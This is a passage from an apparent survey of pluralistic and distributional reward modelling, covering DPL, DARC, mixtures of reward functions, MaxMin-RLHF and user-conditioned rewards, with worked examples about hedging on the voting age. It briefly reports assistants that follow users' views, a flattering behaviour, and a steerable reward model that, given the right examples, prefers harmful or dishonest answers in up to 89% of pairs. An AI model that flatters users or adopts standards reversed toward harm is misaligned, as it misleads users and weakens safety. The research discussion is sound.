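| Model trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful reply | Helpfulness accuracy |
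|---|---|---|
| Standard, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution didn't help without the low quantile, and both DPL models then preferred the harmful reply more often than the standard model did. The quantile helped because a harmful reply can score very well on one criterion and terribly on the other, which gives it a wide distribution with a low bottom end. A standard model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful reply 3.7% of the time, but its helpfulness accuracy was 49.5%, about chance.

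### Finding the pairs that divide people

Zhang and colleagues tested the original form of DPL on real disagreements between annotators, using MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the datasets on which single-score reward models had failed to identify sharply divided pairs. DPL identified these pairs only slightly better than chance, and it was much worse than the single-score models at predicting which answer annotators preferred.

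The paper's mean-variance model learns from more of what annotators recorded. If two sampled scores are less than 0.5 apart, the model predicts a tie. A difference of 0.5 to 1.5 means a slight preference, and a larger difference means a significant one. Training matches the predicted share of each label to the actual share.

Zhang and colleagues also drop the assumption that a person's opinions of the two answers are independent. They give the difference between the scores a variance of σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B), where the correlation ρ rises with the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. This makes sense for two similar answers. But ρ should be negative for opposing arguments about the voting age, and the method doesn't allow that, so the model would have to exaggerate the spread of each argument's scores to fit people's choices.

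HelpSteer2 contains individual ratings, so they also trained a classification model on it to predict the share of annotators who would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. The model identifies divisive answers by multiplying its predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5.

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
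| Original mean-and-variance DPL | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Zhang and colleagues' classification model | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new mean-variance model detects disagreement without losing accuracy, but even an AUROC of 0.648 would produce many false alarms. About 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs sharply divide annotators. If the model's divisiveness scores followed bell curves of equal width for these pairs and for the rest, and a developer flagged the top 15%, only about 27% of the flagged pairs would be ones that sharply divide annotators.

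### Why pairwise choices don't determine the spread

Part of the difficulty is that different means and spreads can predict exactly the same choices, as Fang and colleagues prove. In the mean-and-variance form, the predicted win rate depends only on the gap between two means relative to their combined spread, so multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number changes no prediction. For example, a 70% win rate fits both a gap of 0.52 with a combined spread of 1 and a gap of 5.2 with a combined spread of 10.

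The scale doesn't affect a ranking of answers by mean minus one standard deviation, because if all the means and spreads double, that difference doubles too. Comparisons between prompts are less safe. Annotators never compare answers to different prompts, so each prompt's means and spreads could have their own multiplier without changing any predicted choice. A wide distribution for an answer about gun control and a narrow one for a recipe might therefore reflect different scales instead of different amounts of disagreement. The reward model's shared parameters make arbitrary differences in scale less likely, but the annotators' choices don't rule them out. Labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" help because Zhang and colleagues tie them to fixed distances between scores.

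Fang and colleagues propose adding two anchor labels per answer. One records whether the answer's quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁, and the other whether it exceeds a high threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of exceeding each threshold, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard bell curve with those shares below them. Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σ · z₁

For example, suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1. If 84% of readers find an answer acceptable and 50% find it good, z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both about 1. If 98% find another answer acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean is also 1, but its standard deviation is only about 0.5. A single threshold at "good" could not distinguish the two answers.

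Few preference datasets include such labels, so the researchers generated them with an existing reward model, Skywork, or with DeepSeek-V4 models as judges. They then trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. Accuracy rose from 73.2% for a mean-and-variance model without anchors to 80.4% with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 82.1% with labels from Skywork. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors scored 58.2%, slightly below an ordinary Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%.

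These experiments are a weak test of whether anchors recover human disagreement. The proof assumes that the anchor labels reflect how satisfaction with an answer varies, but Skywork gives each answer only one score, so the learned spread may partly measure how hard that score is to predict. The gain in accuracy may also come from extra guidance from a stronger model. Using anchor labels from several people per answer would make the test stronger.

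### Opinions with two peaks

Even an accurate standard deviation doesn't show whether opinion has one broad peak or two separate ones. To allow for both, Wang and colleagues use diffusion, a technique best known for generating images. A frozen language model reads the prompt and the answer, and a small network conditioned on its hidden state turns random noise into a score over ten steps. Repeating this 32 times with different noise produces 32 scores, whose distribution can take any shape.

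They report that 28% of the answers in HelpSteer2 had helpfulness ratings in separate clusters, and that 24% had both low and high ratings. With only three to five annotators per answer, one unusual rating can create a cluster, so these figures don't show that annotators fall into stable camps.

The model's scores formed separate clusters more often when people disagreed. This happened for 37.6% of answers whose helpfulness ratings were within one point of each other, 55.5% of those with a wider range, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. However, the model also predicted divided opinion for more than a third of the answers on which people roughly agreed.

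Wang and colleagues also used the Wasserstein distance to measure how close the predicted distributions came to the human ones. It reflects how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that used the dataset's overall distribution for every answer. For correctness, the model again did better on this measure, but the baseline did better on two others.

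These results come from a version trained on ratings. For a second version, trained on pairwise choices, the researchers had to invent target scores, 0.5 for the winner of each pair and −0.5 for the loser. The score distribution for an answer that wins half its comparisons could then appear to have two peaks, even if nobody feels strongly about the answer.

### Choosing among candidate answers

Developers can use the spread without retraining the assistant by having it generate several answers and picking one. Wang and colleagues scored these answers by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations. With 32 answers to choose from, this raised average accuracy only from 57.64% to 57.80%. Letting the reward model abstain helped much more. On one benchmark's helpfulness comparisons, leaving out its least certain 30% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest from 80.8% to 88.1%.

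Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, put disagreement at the centre of the choice. If R is people's satisfaction with an answer, they compute

V = −(1/β) · ln(average of exp(−βR))

Here β sets how cautious the rule is and is unrelated to the penalty on moving away from the starting model. When β is near zero, V is close to average satisfaction, and as β grows, V approaches the satisfaction of the least satisfied person. In the version that did best, the developer finds the candidates whose V is close to the highest, then picks the one with the smallest spread.

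Human raters scored the results on prompts from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. The baseline picked the candidate with the highest estimated average reward.

| Prompts | Method | Average rating | Standard deviation among raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Highest average reward | 7.56 | 0.67 |
| All | DARC, smallest spread | 8.08 | 0.55 |
| Most divided fifth | Highest average reward | 7.62 | 1.00 |
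| Most divided fifth | DARC, smallest spread | 8.34 | 0.65 |

On the least divided fifth of the prompts, the average gain was only about 0.13 points, and the two methods tied on 80 of 100 prompts.

If the baseline had ranked candidates by everyone's true satisfaction, no other rule could have beaten its average rating. DARC did beat it, so some of the improvement probably came from avoiding candidates whose quality the baseline had overestimated. That is a good reason to be cautious about reward models, but it doesn't show that people prefer less divisive answers.

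Developers rarely have several human ratings for every candidate, so Zou and colleagues also offer a substitute. They reword each answer several times while preserving its style and measure how much the reward model's score changes. The rank correlation between this measure and human disagreement was 0.65, but fell to 0.41 after they controlled for average reward and length. The measure is useful for screening, but an answer can also get a high value because the reward model is sensitive to wording that people don't care about.

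### How caution can increase hedging

Suppose that 90% of people value a one-sided answer about the voting age at 0.75 and the other 10% value it at 0.48, while everyone values a both-sides answer at 0.68. The one-sided answer then has a mean of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.723 and a standard deviation of 0.27 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.081. The both-sides answer has a standard deviation of zero, so it scores 0.68 under every rule.

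| Scoring rule | One-sided | Both-sides | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.723 | 0.68 | One-sided |
| Mean minus 0.4 standard deviations | 0.691 | 0.68 | One-sided |
| Mean minus 1 standard deviation | 0.642 | 0.68 | Both-sides |
| 0.01 quantile | 0.48 | 0.68 | Both-sides |

Nine out of ten people prefer the one-sided answer, and it is better on average, but a cautious developer would train the assistant to hedge. The both-sides answer scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 0.53 standard deviations or, with the formula from *DARC*, once β exceeds about 7.8.

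With the penalty, a majority also has to be larger before the assistant takes its side. With these values, the one-sided answer has the higher mean if more than about 74% of people agree with it. Subtracting one standard deviation raises that threshold to about 95%. An assistant trained this way would hedge even on questions that hardly divide the public.

Ranking answers by a low quantile of their predicted scores favours those that do tolerably well by every standard. This is why DPL models came to prefer safe replies to harmful ones. The effect is welcome when one of the standards is harm, but on the question of the voting age it lets a tenth of readers block an answer that the rest prefer.

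The effect also depends on why the developer is cautious. Zou and colleagues derive one penalty from the risk of misjudging an answer's average, and that penalty shrinks as more raters are added. In the voting-age example, a simple 95% lower bound on the average subtracts 1.645/√n standard deviations, where n is the number of raters. If the raters reflect the population, ten are enough for the one-sided answer to win. If the developer instead wants to avoid displeasing anyone, adding raters won't change the result.

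Caution can also favor the one-sided answer, because some people dislike hearing both sides. Suppose that 80% of people value the both-sides answer at 0.72 and 20% find it evasive and value it at 0.50. Its mean is 0.676 and its standard deviation is 0.088, so its score after the penalty is 0.588, lower than the one-sided answer's 0.642. In the balanced-approval survey, conservatives' approval of balanced answers dropped by a large amount on abortion, which suggests that this could happen on some issues but doesn't show how often.

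A very large penalty for disagreement could even reward deflection. If everyone values an evasive answer at 0.6, it scores higher than the one-sided answer once the penalty exceeds about 1.5 standard deviations. A both-sides answer that everyone values at 0.68 would still score higher than the evasive one, if the assistant produced it.

A similar penalty can apply to criteria instead of people. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) replace the average of several rubric scores with a formula of the same form as V, so a poor result on one criterion counts for more. When the differences between criteria are small, the formula is roughly the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Its best score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, averaged 0.254 over five training runs, compared with 0.207 for a method that averaged the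 criteria.

If a rubric includes fair treatment of opposing views, this scoring would penalise a one-sided answer more heavily than an ordinary average does. Adding a criterion for answering the question directly would also increase the penalty for a both-sides answer, so the best score might go to an answer that treats both sides fairly and then reaches a conclusion. Montero and colleagues warn that their method can amplify noise from an unreliable criterion, so an AI judge that mistakes deflection for balance could do more damage than it would under an average.

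### Using the spread without penalising disagreement

Developers can use the spread of predicted scores to find contested answers without lowering those answers' scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that people examine the answers with wide distributions before a company deploys a model. A reviewer might find that some concern abortion and others concern how long a recipe should be, and decide that only the abortion answers need a policy on taking sides.

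Zhang and colleagues also examined WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores answers to real users' requests. They ran their classification model on the answers of five leading assistants and read the 50 prompts with the most divisive answers. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred compliance. Another eight prompts were underspecified. In six of those, an assistant asked the user for clarification, and it lost in five of the six. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks, so that an assistant doesn't lose points for consistently following a reasonable policy.

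When the spread in scores comes from something the user can supply, the assistant could also ask for it. In the college-admissions example, a question about family finances would show whether to mention the Pell Grant. On the voting age, the assistant could ask whether the user wants an argument for one side or an overview. Asking for the user's own opinion is riskier, because the assistant might then tailor its answer to please them. If the assistant asked a question on every contested topic, users might see it as another form of deflection. A developer who wants clarifying questions would have to make sure the judge or reward model doesn't mark them down, as the WildBench judge usually did.

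A third option is to remove divided pairs from the training data, which keeps a reward model from turning a narrow majority into a decisive score. But the remaining pairs can still favour hedging. In the strength-of-feeling example, H is the both-sides answer, and 45% of annotators chose A over H, 59% chose A over B, and 66% chose H over B. If a developer drops every pair with a split closer than 60/40, only the comparison between H and B remains, and A's score has to be inferred from comparisons on other questions. Removing all the pairs on a divided question avoids this. The assistant's answers would then depend on its starting model, on preferences the reward model learned from other subjects, and on any written rules.

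The least intrusive option is to rank answers by their mean score and use the spread only for monitoring, which leaves the assistant's behaviour unchanged. Supporters and opponents of voting at 16 would still get the same answer, because the distribution of an answer's scores shows that people disagree about it but not which view a particular user holds.

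## Several reward functions, and rewards conditioned on the user

An assistant can give different answers to supporters and opponents of voting at 16 only if its developer trains it on more than one reward function, or on one that takes information about the user as an input. Either approach would reduce the pooling that, according to the averaging hypothesis, causes the hedged voice. But neither guarantees less hedging, and one objective meant to protect minorities makes hedging more likely.

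### Covering views, matching shares or following a request

In 2024, Sorensen and co-authors described three aims that developers can have for an assistant that serves people who disagree. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use these aims to sort later research. Under Overton pluralism, named after the range of ideas the public finds acceptable, the assistant covers the views that people support. Under distributional pluralism, its answers match how common each view is in some population. Under steerable pluralism, it follows a perspective that someone specifies.

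Suppose 60% of users support lowering the voting age. An Overton assistant gives everyone an answer that presents both sides. A distributional assistant argues for the change in 60% of its replies and against it in 40%, regardless of who is asking. A steerable assistant argues for whichever side the user requests.

So a both-sides answer is one way to serve a divided public, but deflection isn't. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring an answer's coverage, the share of people's views that appear in it, and its validity, the share of its views that people hold. An answer that calls the issue complex and names no position has zero coverage.

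Matching the population lowers average approval. The earlier examples used approval values of 0.75 for an answer on the user's own side, 0.68 for a both-sides answer and 0.48 for an answer on the other side. These are close to the average ratings in the balanced-approval survey. With these values, an assistant that picks a side at random in a 60/40 ratio gets average approval of about 0.62, compared with 0.68 if it always gives the both-sides answer.

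### Mixtures of reward functions

Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose replacing the single reward function with a small weighted set and training a separate assistant on each function. They don't need to know who the annotators are. For any two answers, the share of functions that prefer the first should match the share of people who do. With weights α that add up to 1, the mixture's share is

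p̂(A, B) = Σⱼ αⱼ · (1 if rⱼ(A) > rⱼ(B), otherwise 0)

The mixture is pairwise calibrated to within ε if the average squared difference between p̂ and the true share is at most ε.

Suppose response A argues for lowering the voting age, B argues against it, and H presents both sides. Suppose also that the public consists of two firm camps. The first column below gives a mixture with one reward function per camp. The second gives a different mixture that predicts exactly the same choices.

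| Ranking | Weight in mixture 1 | Weight in mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, H, B | 60% | 20% |
| B, H, A | 40% | 0% |
| H, A, B | 0% | 40% |
| B, A, H | 0% | 40% |

In both mixtures, reward functions with 60% of the weight rank A above H, 60% rank A above B, and 60% rank H above B. Both are therefore perfectly calibrated. But if training moves each assistant to the answer its function scores highest, mixture 1 contains only committed assistants, while 40% of mixture 2 hedges. A developer can't tell from pairwise calibration alone which of the two to expect, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge.

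Even in mixture 1, an assistant may hedge if its reward function scores H only slightly below the top answer, because pairwise calibration depends on the order of the answers and not on the gaps between their scores.

To find a mixture, the researchers add one function at a time. They train the first on the share of annotators who chose each answer, so a 60/40 split isn't reduced to a majority label. If that function scores A higher, the mixture gives A 100%, which is 40 points above the annotators' 60%. They train the second function on that error, which pushes it to score B higher, and then readjust all the weights. They need this shortcut because finding a perfectly calibrated mixture is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. An approximate mixture can be small, since the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where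 ε is the allowed calibration error.

The researchers trained mixtures of up to eight reward functions, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on four datasets. Human annotators labelled three of these: MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries. The preferences in the fourth, PersonalLLM, come from the scores of ten AI models. On all four datasets, mixtures of two to four functions matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single ranking could, and the gains tapered off at around six functions.

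That is an easy standard to beat. A single ranking has to put one answer first, so on a 60/40 split it is always off by at least 40 points. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model could predict the 60% exactly, but the comparison doesn't count this. The researchers ignore it because one reward function still yields one assistant, however well its probabilities fit.

They also had each function rank 100 answers to the same prompt to check whether the functions differed. On MultiPref, the rank correlations between pairs of functions ran from −0.33 to 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 is what random rankings would give. The functions weren't copies of one another, but noise in weak reward models could also produce low correlations. The researchers didn't check whether the top answers were one-sided or hedged.

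A small mixture can't always preserve everyone's pairwise preferences. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study how to represent many people's rankings with a few equally weighted ones. If 60% of people put A above B, for example, at least three out of five representative rankings should too. They prove that, however many representative rankings are used (two or more), some populations make it impossible to meet this standard for every pair at once. It can always be met when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the answers can be placed on a line so that each person likes answers less the further they lie to either side of their favourite. Preferences over three answers are single-peaked if at least one answer is nobody's last choice. H is often such an answer, but the guarantee can fail if some people dislike hearing both sides more than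 they dislike the opposing argument.

A developer with a calibrated mixture still has to decide which assistant answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe three options that follow Sorensen's aims. The system can show all the assistants' answers or merge them into one, it can pick the assistant that best fits a user's stated preference, or it can pick one at random according to the weights. Merging could bring back the both-sides answer, even though every assistant had taken a position. Halpern and colleagues say that for highly contested issues, a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than one that mirrors the population.

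### Maximising the worst-off group's reward

A developer who learns a separate reward for each group can also use them to train one assistant. One rule is to make the lowest group's average reward as high as possible:

choose the assistant π that maximises min over groups g of (average reward of π's answers for g)

As before, training would add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and co-authors, is named after this kind of objective.

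| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the change | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Both sides | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Against the change | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

The both-sides answer wins by a wide margin. Tossing a coin between the one-sided answers would give each group only 0.615. The sizes of the groups don't matter under this objective, so the assistant would hedge even if 99% of people supported the change. That makes it the wrong objective for a developer who wants less hedging. An average over everyone would favour the majority's side once about 74% of people agreed with it.

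The result changes if one group strongly dislikes the both-sides answer. Suppose opponents value it at only 0.5. The best assistant would then argue for the change half the time and against it the other half, which would give each group 0.615 on average.

The result also depends on how the developer draws the groups. If the groups are the young and the old, and 90% of each support the change, an answer in favour averages 0.723 in both groups and beats the both-sides answer. Opponents of the change are worse off, but the calculation doesn't count them as a separate group.

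Comparing groups also requires a common scale, which Bradley-Terry rewards lack. Subtracting 1 from all of the opponents' scores changes none of their predicted choices, but it makes them the worst-off group whatever the assistant says, so the best assistant always argues against the change. A developer must first decide how to line up the groups' scales, which can determine whose side the assistant takes.

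### Rewards that depend on the user

With a conditional reward, the developer trains one reward model and gives it information z about the user:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, winner | z) − r(x, loser | z))

The same answer can now get a high score for one user and a low score for another. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to supply z. The developer can put the user's past comparisons in the reward model's prompt, summarise them in words, compress them into a list of numbers called an embedding, or adjust some of the model's parameters for each user.

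The simplest option is to put a user's past comparisons in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in that history, so that it described someone with the opposite tastes. The reward models still kept 85.95% of the predictions they had initially got right. The history did affect the models, since including it had raised one model's training accuracy from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. A reward model like this might learn that someone often asks about politics without learning which side they prefer.

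Their alternative, called P-TTT, stores the direction of each past choice in a small set of weights. Let k₊ and k₋ be the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, and v a direction associated with higher reward. For each past comparison, the weights W change by

W_new = W + η · v · (k₊ − k₋)ᵀ

where η sets the size of the step. A new answer then gains reward if its representation is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected one's. If someone reverses all the labels, the change in the gap between two new answers' rewards has the same size and the opposite sign, at least in the simplified model that the researchers analyse. In the experiment, reversing the labels changed 77.81% of P-TTT's initially correct predictions.

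The table shows how often reward models based on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the answer that the user preferred.

| Information about the user | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Written summary (PLUS) | 51.8% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Embedding (VPL) | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
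| User-specific parameters (MRM) | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| User-specific weights (P-TTT) | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

All of these users are simulated. Those in UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 were constructed to care about different qualities of an answer, and those in PersonalLLM are combinations of existing reward models. They are probably more consistent than people, so accuracy may be lower with real users. The reward models tested were also very small, and larger ones might make better use of a history in the prompt.

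Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, start from real questions and users' past questions in a dataset called LaMP-QA. Each question comes with a rubric listing what the asker wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and one that avoided it, which gave 2,830 pairs. The users themselves didn't choose between the answers.

The highest accuracy was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash on lifestyle questions, but the test left out the user's history, so this score doesn't measure personalisation. Some answers looked better to anyone. Human raters gave the answers that followed the rubric 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, depending on the topic, and the others 4.30 to 4.55. Accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues added the raw history to the reward models' input. It recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when they first trained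 another model to turn the history into a rubric for the current question. Reward models designed for personalisation did no better than general ones in the main test. VPL scored between 58% and 67%, although Ma and colleagues had to adapt it to data with only one question per user.

If a conditional reward works, an assistant that receives the same information about the user should learn to agree with them. But the information has to reveal the user's position. If users' histories show only that they like short answers, the reward model can't distinguish supporters from opponents, so it still pools their choices on the voting age. If the pooled reward favoured a both-sides answer, these users would get a shorter version of it.

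### Standards supplied at use time

A steerable reward takes its standard from instructions or examples, so changing the standard requires no retraining. The developer might describe the user in the prompt or include a few comparisons showing which answers should count as better. The system can then generate several answers and show the user the one with the highest score.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests the use of descriptions of users by simulating 288 people. Each combines one of 18 sets of values, taken from responses to the World Values Survey, with one of 16 combinations of stylistic tastes, such as a liking for warm or concise answers. GPT-4o answered 24 questions from PRISM with responses that reflected opposite values, then rewrote the responses in different styles. Two reward models and four language models acting as judges evaluated the resulting 165,888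 comparisons.

With a full profile of about 200 statements on values and four on style, the best model chose the right answer about 75% of the time. With only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy exceeded 99%. That high accuracy is partly a result of the design, because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly with the relevant information. The drop to 75% still shows that the models had trouble finding the useful part of a long profile.

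When a profile didn't say which mattered more, the models followed the user's style more often than the user's values, by about 33 percentage points on average. An assistant steered this way might match a conservative user's preferred tone while ignoring the user's politics.

On issues such as abortion, the answer that Ghate and colleagues count as wrong is sometimes just more neutral than the one they count as right, so in those cases a reward model gets credit for preferring the more committed answer. This assumes that users always want an answer closer to their own values, but people in the balanced-approval survey approved of balanced answers almost as much as of answers on their own side.

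Steering by examples is the subject of Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*. Their reward model reads N example comparisons before it scores an answer, and outputs a utility u and a confidence s. For two answers, a and b, it predicts

μ = σ(u(a) − u(b))

τ = softplus(s(a)) + softplus(s(b)) + 1, where softplus(t) = ln(1 + exp(t))

Here μ is the estimated chance that a is preferred under the standard in the examples, and τ measures how much evidence supports that estimate. Together they define a distribution over the true chance, Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ), which narrows as τ grows.

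During training, a penalty pulls this distribution towards a uniform one that treats every chance as equally likely. The penalty has weight λ/N, so it weakens as the examples accumulate. For a recorded winner, the best prediction is

μ* = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

With λ at 0.1, this is about 92% for one example and 99% for eight. An ordinary Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the predicted chance approaches 100%.

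On RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, the model's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. A fixed Bradley-Terry model scored 70.2%, so on an ordinary standard the examples did little more than recover the accuracy lost by making the model flexible. Its advantage over a fixed model appears when the standard changes. Hong and colleagues reversed a share of the examples and tested the model on pairs about moral dilemmas. With 64 examples, the share of its choices that followed the reversed standard differed from the share of reversed examples by 7.6 percentage points on average.

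With such a model, a developer could control how much hedging is rewarded by supplying examples in which either both-sides answers or direct answers are preferred. The researchers didn't test this, and their examples came from existing preference datasets, not from individual users.

| Study | Source of the preferences | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise calibration | Annotators' votes in three datasets, AI models' scores in one | Two to four functions match vote shares better than any single ranking |
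| Test-time training | Simulated users | 61% to 75% accuracy with P-TTT |
| Personalized RewardBench | Rubrics for real users' questions | At most 76% without users' histories |
| EVALUESTEER | Simulated users based on survey responses | About 75% with the full profile, over 99% with the relevant part |
| Bayesian steerable reward | Existing preference datasets | 60.5% with one example, 70.8% with 64 |

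### When guessing the user's side pays off

Suppose the user hasn't stated a position, and the assistant can either guess it or give a both-sides answer. If the guess is right with probability p, expected approval is 0.75p + 0.48(1 − p). This exceeds 0.68 only if

p > (0.68 − 0.48) / (0.75 − 0.48) ≈ 0.74

A correct guess gains 0.07 over the both-sides answer, while a wrong one loses 0.20, so the assistant needs nearly three correct guesses to make up for each mistake. In a population split 60/40, always guessing the majority's side therefore scores worse on average than giving the both-sides answer.

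We can't infer from the accuracies in these studies whether a reward model would reach 74%, because they measure how well models choose between answers that differ in style, quality or general values. Nobody has shown that a model with 75% accuracy on simulated profiles can predict a real person's view on the voting age equally well.

A developer can gain more from knowing when a guess is reliable than from a small rise in overall accuracy. Suppose the system guesses right 90% of the time for half its users and 60% of the time for the rest. If it always guesses, it is right 75% of the time and average approval is 0.6825, barely above the 0.68 for hedging with everyone. If it takes a side only with the first half and gives the rest a both-sides answer, the average rises to about 0.70. So even an assistant designed to please each user individually would still hedge with some of them.

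The threshold is lower for people who dislike balance. If someone values the both-sides answer at 0.6, a guess needs to be right only about 44% of the time. If the user states a position or asks for an argument, the assistant doesn't need to guess.

### Flattery and fragmentation

An answer that gets 0.75 for agreeing with the user isn't necessarily good for the user. This is Vishwarupe and colleagues' main objection to personalisation. If an assistant adapts to each person's view, its answers to all users together include every view, but each user sees only their own.

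They want the assistant to say when a view is one of several reasonable ones, to point out conflicts with other values or evidence, and to change its position only when given a reason. In their small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to follow the user's view and scored poorly on revising their positions for good reasons.

Supporters of conditional rewards can reply that a user who asks for the best case for voting at 16 isn't being flattered. The objection is strongest when the system infers the user's position and adopts it without being asked. A developer could let the user's history affect length, tone and level of detail, but change the assistant's stance only on request. Reward models already follow stylistic preferences more readily than values, so this restriction would give up the kind of conditioning that works less well.

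Halpern and colleagues instead keep their mixtures small, partly to avoid the echo chambers that extreme personalisation could create. But on a question with two sides, two reward functions are enough to create two echo chambers if the system matches each user to the assistant they find most agreeable. Showing users answers from several assistants lets supporters and opponents read the same arguments.

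Random selection fragments the public in another way, because two people who ask the same question can get opposite answers by chance. A user who asks only once could not tell that the assistant might have argued the other side.

### Sparse data, stereotypes and privacy

Most users provide few comparisons, and hardly any of those will be about the voting age. Wang and colleagues warn that adjusting a model's parameters on so little feedback can make it fit noise in the data. P-TTT starts from weights shared by all users, which should help, but the tests with simulated users don't show how many choices a real person would have to make. Pairwise calibration avoids the problem during training by pooling anonymous votes, but the problem returns when the system has to match a particular user to one of the assistants.

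Group labels such as age, religion or country, which developers might use to fill the gap, are a poor guide to an individual's view. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out that people who share all their recorded traits can still disagree sharply. Labels can also lead a model to exaggerate the differences between groups. Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing models on questions where groups barely differ. If a model gives older and younger users opposite answers to such a question, its answers overstate how much the groups disagree.

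Averages can hide these errors. In one of their hypothetical examples, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer an option, but a model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Its prediction is correct for the overall share, which is 50%, but off by 60 percentage points for each group.

One reply is to use people's observed choices instead of labels, and to supplement the data from groups with little data using data from larger groups. Estimates for smaller groups are still less reliable, and a history of choices reveals more about a person than an age bracket does. Ghate and colleagues say that a system that builds profiles should get explicit permission, explain how it uses the data and let users inspect or delete it. User-specific weights need the same protection, because they can still reveal a user's political leaning after the system removes the original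 comparisons from its input.

Collecting less data may reduce accuracy only slightly. In *EVALUESTEER*, models did far better when given only the few relevant statements than when given the full profile. An assistant could also ask whether the user wants an argument for one side or an overview, which would require no stored profile.

### Limits on what preferences can change

A reward model that can be steered toward any standard can also be steered toward a bad one. Hong and colleagues gave their model examples in which the more harmful or dishonest answer was labeled as better, and it then preferred such answers in up to 89% of new pairs. They present this as evidence of how well the model can be steered. In a public assistant, the same flexibility would let anyone who can supply the examples reverse the standard for safety as well as for style.

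The usual remedy is to keep some rules outside the part that users can change. For example, the system could first reject answers that fail a fixed safety check, then rank the rest by the user's reward. Adding a safety score to the user's reward would be weaker, because a strong enough user preference could outweigh the safety score.

Removing unusual reward functions from a mixture is not a substitute. Halpern, Micha and colleagues prove that a developer can discard extreme outliers, meaning functions that disagree with the population far more than the best single function does, without losing too much calibration. But this guarantee is of little use when people are divided. On MultiPref, even a function that always sided with the majority would disagree with about 37% of annotators' choices. If the mixture's typical error is 10 percentage points, a function would have to disagree with more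 than 100% of choices to count as an outlier, so the theorem doesn't justify removing any. A harmful preference can also be popular, and then it wouldn't be an outlier under any definition based on disagreement.

Someone therefore has to decide which answers stay the same for every user. This brings back a single standard, as critics can object, but the standard can be narrow and cover only questions such as whether slavery is wrong, which OpenAI's Model Spec also exempts from neutrality. Questions such as abortion are harder because some users consider one of the positions harmful in itself. If a developer uses the safety check to block either position, the assistant takes a side for everyone, but if the developer allows both, some users will think the limits are too weak.
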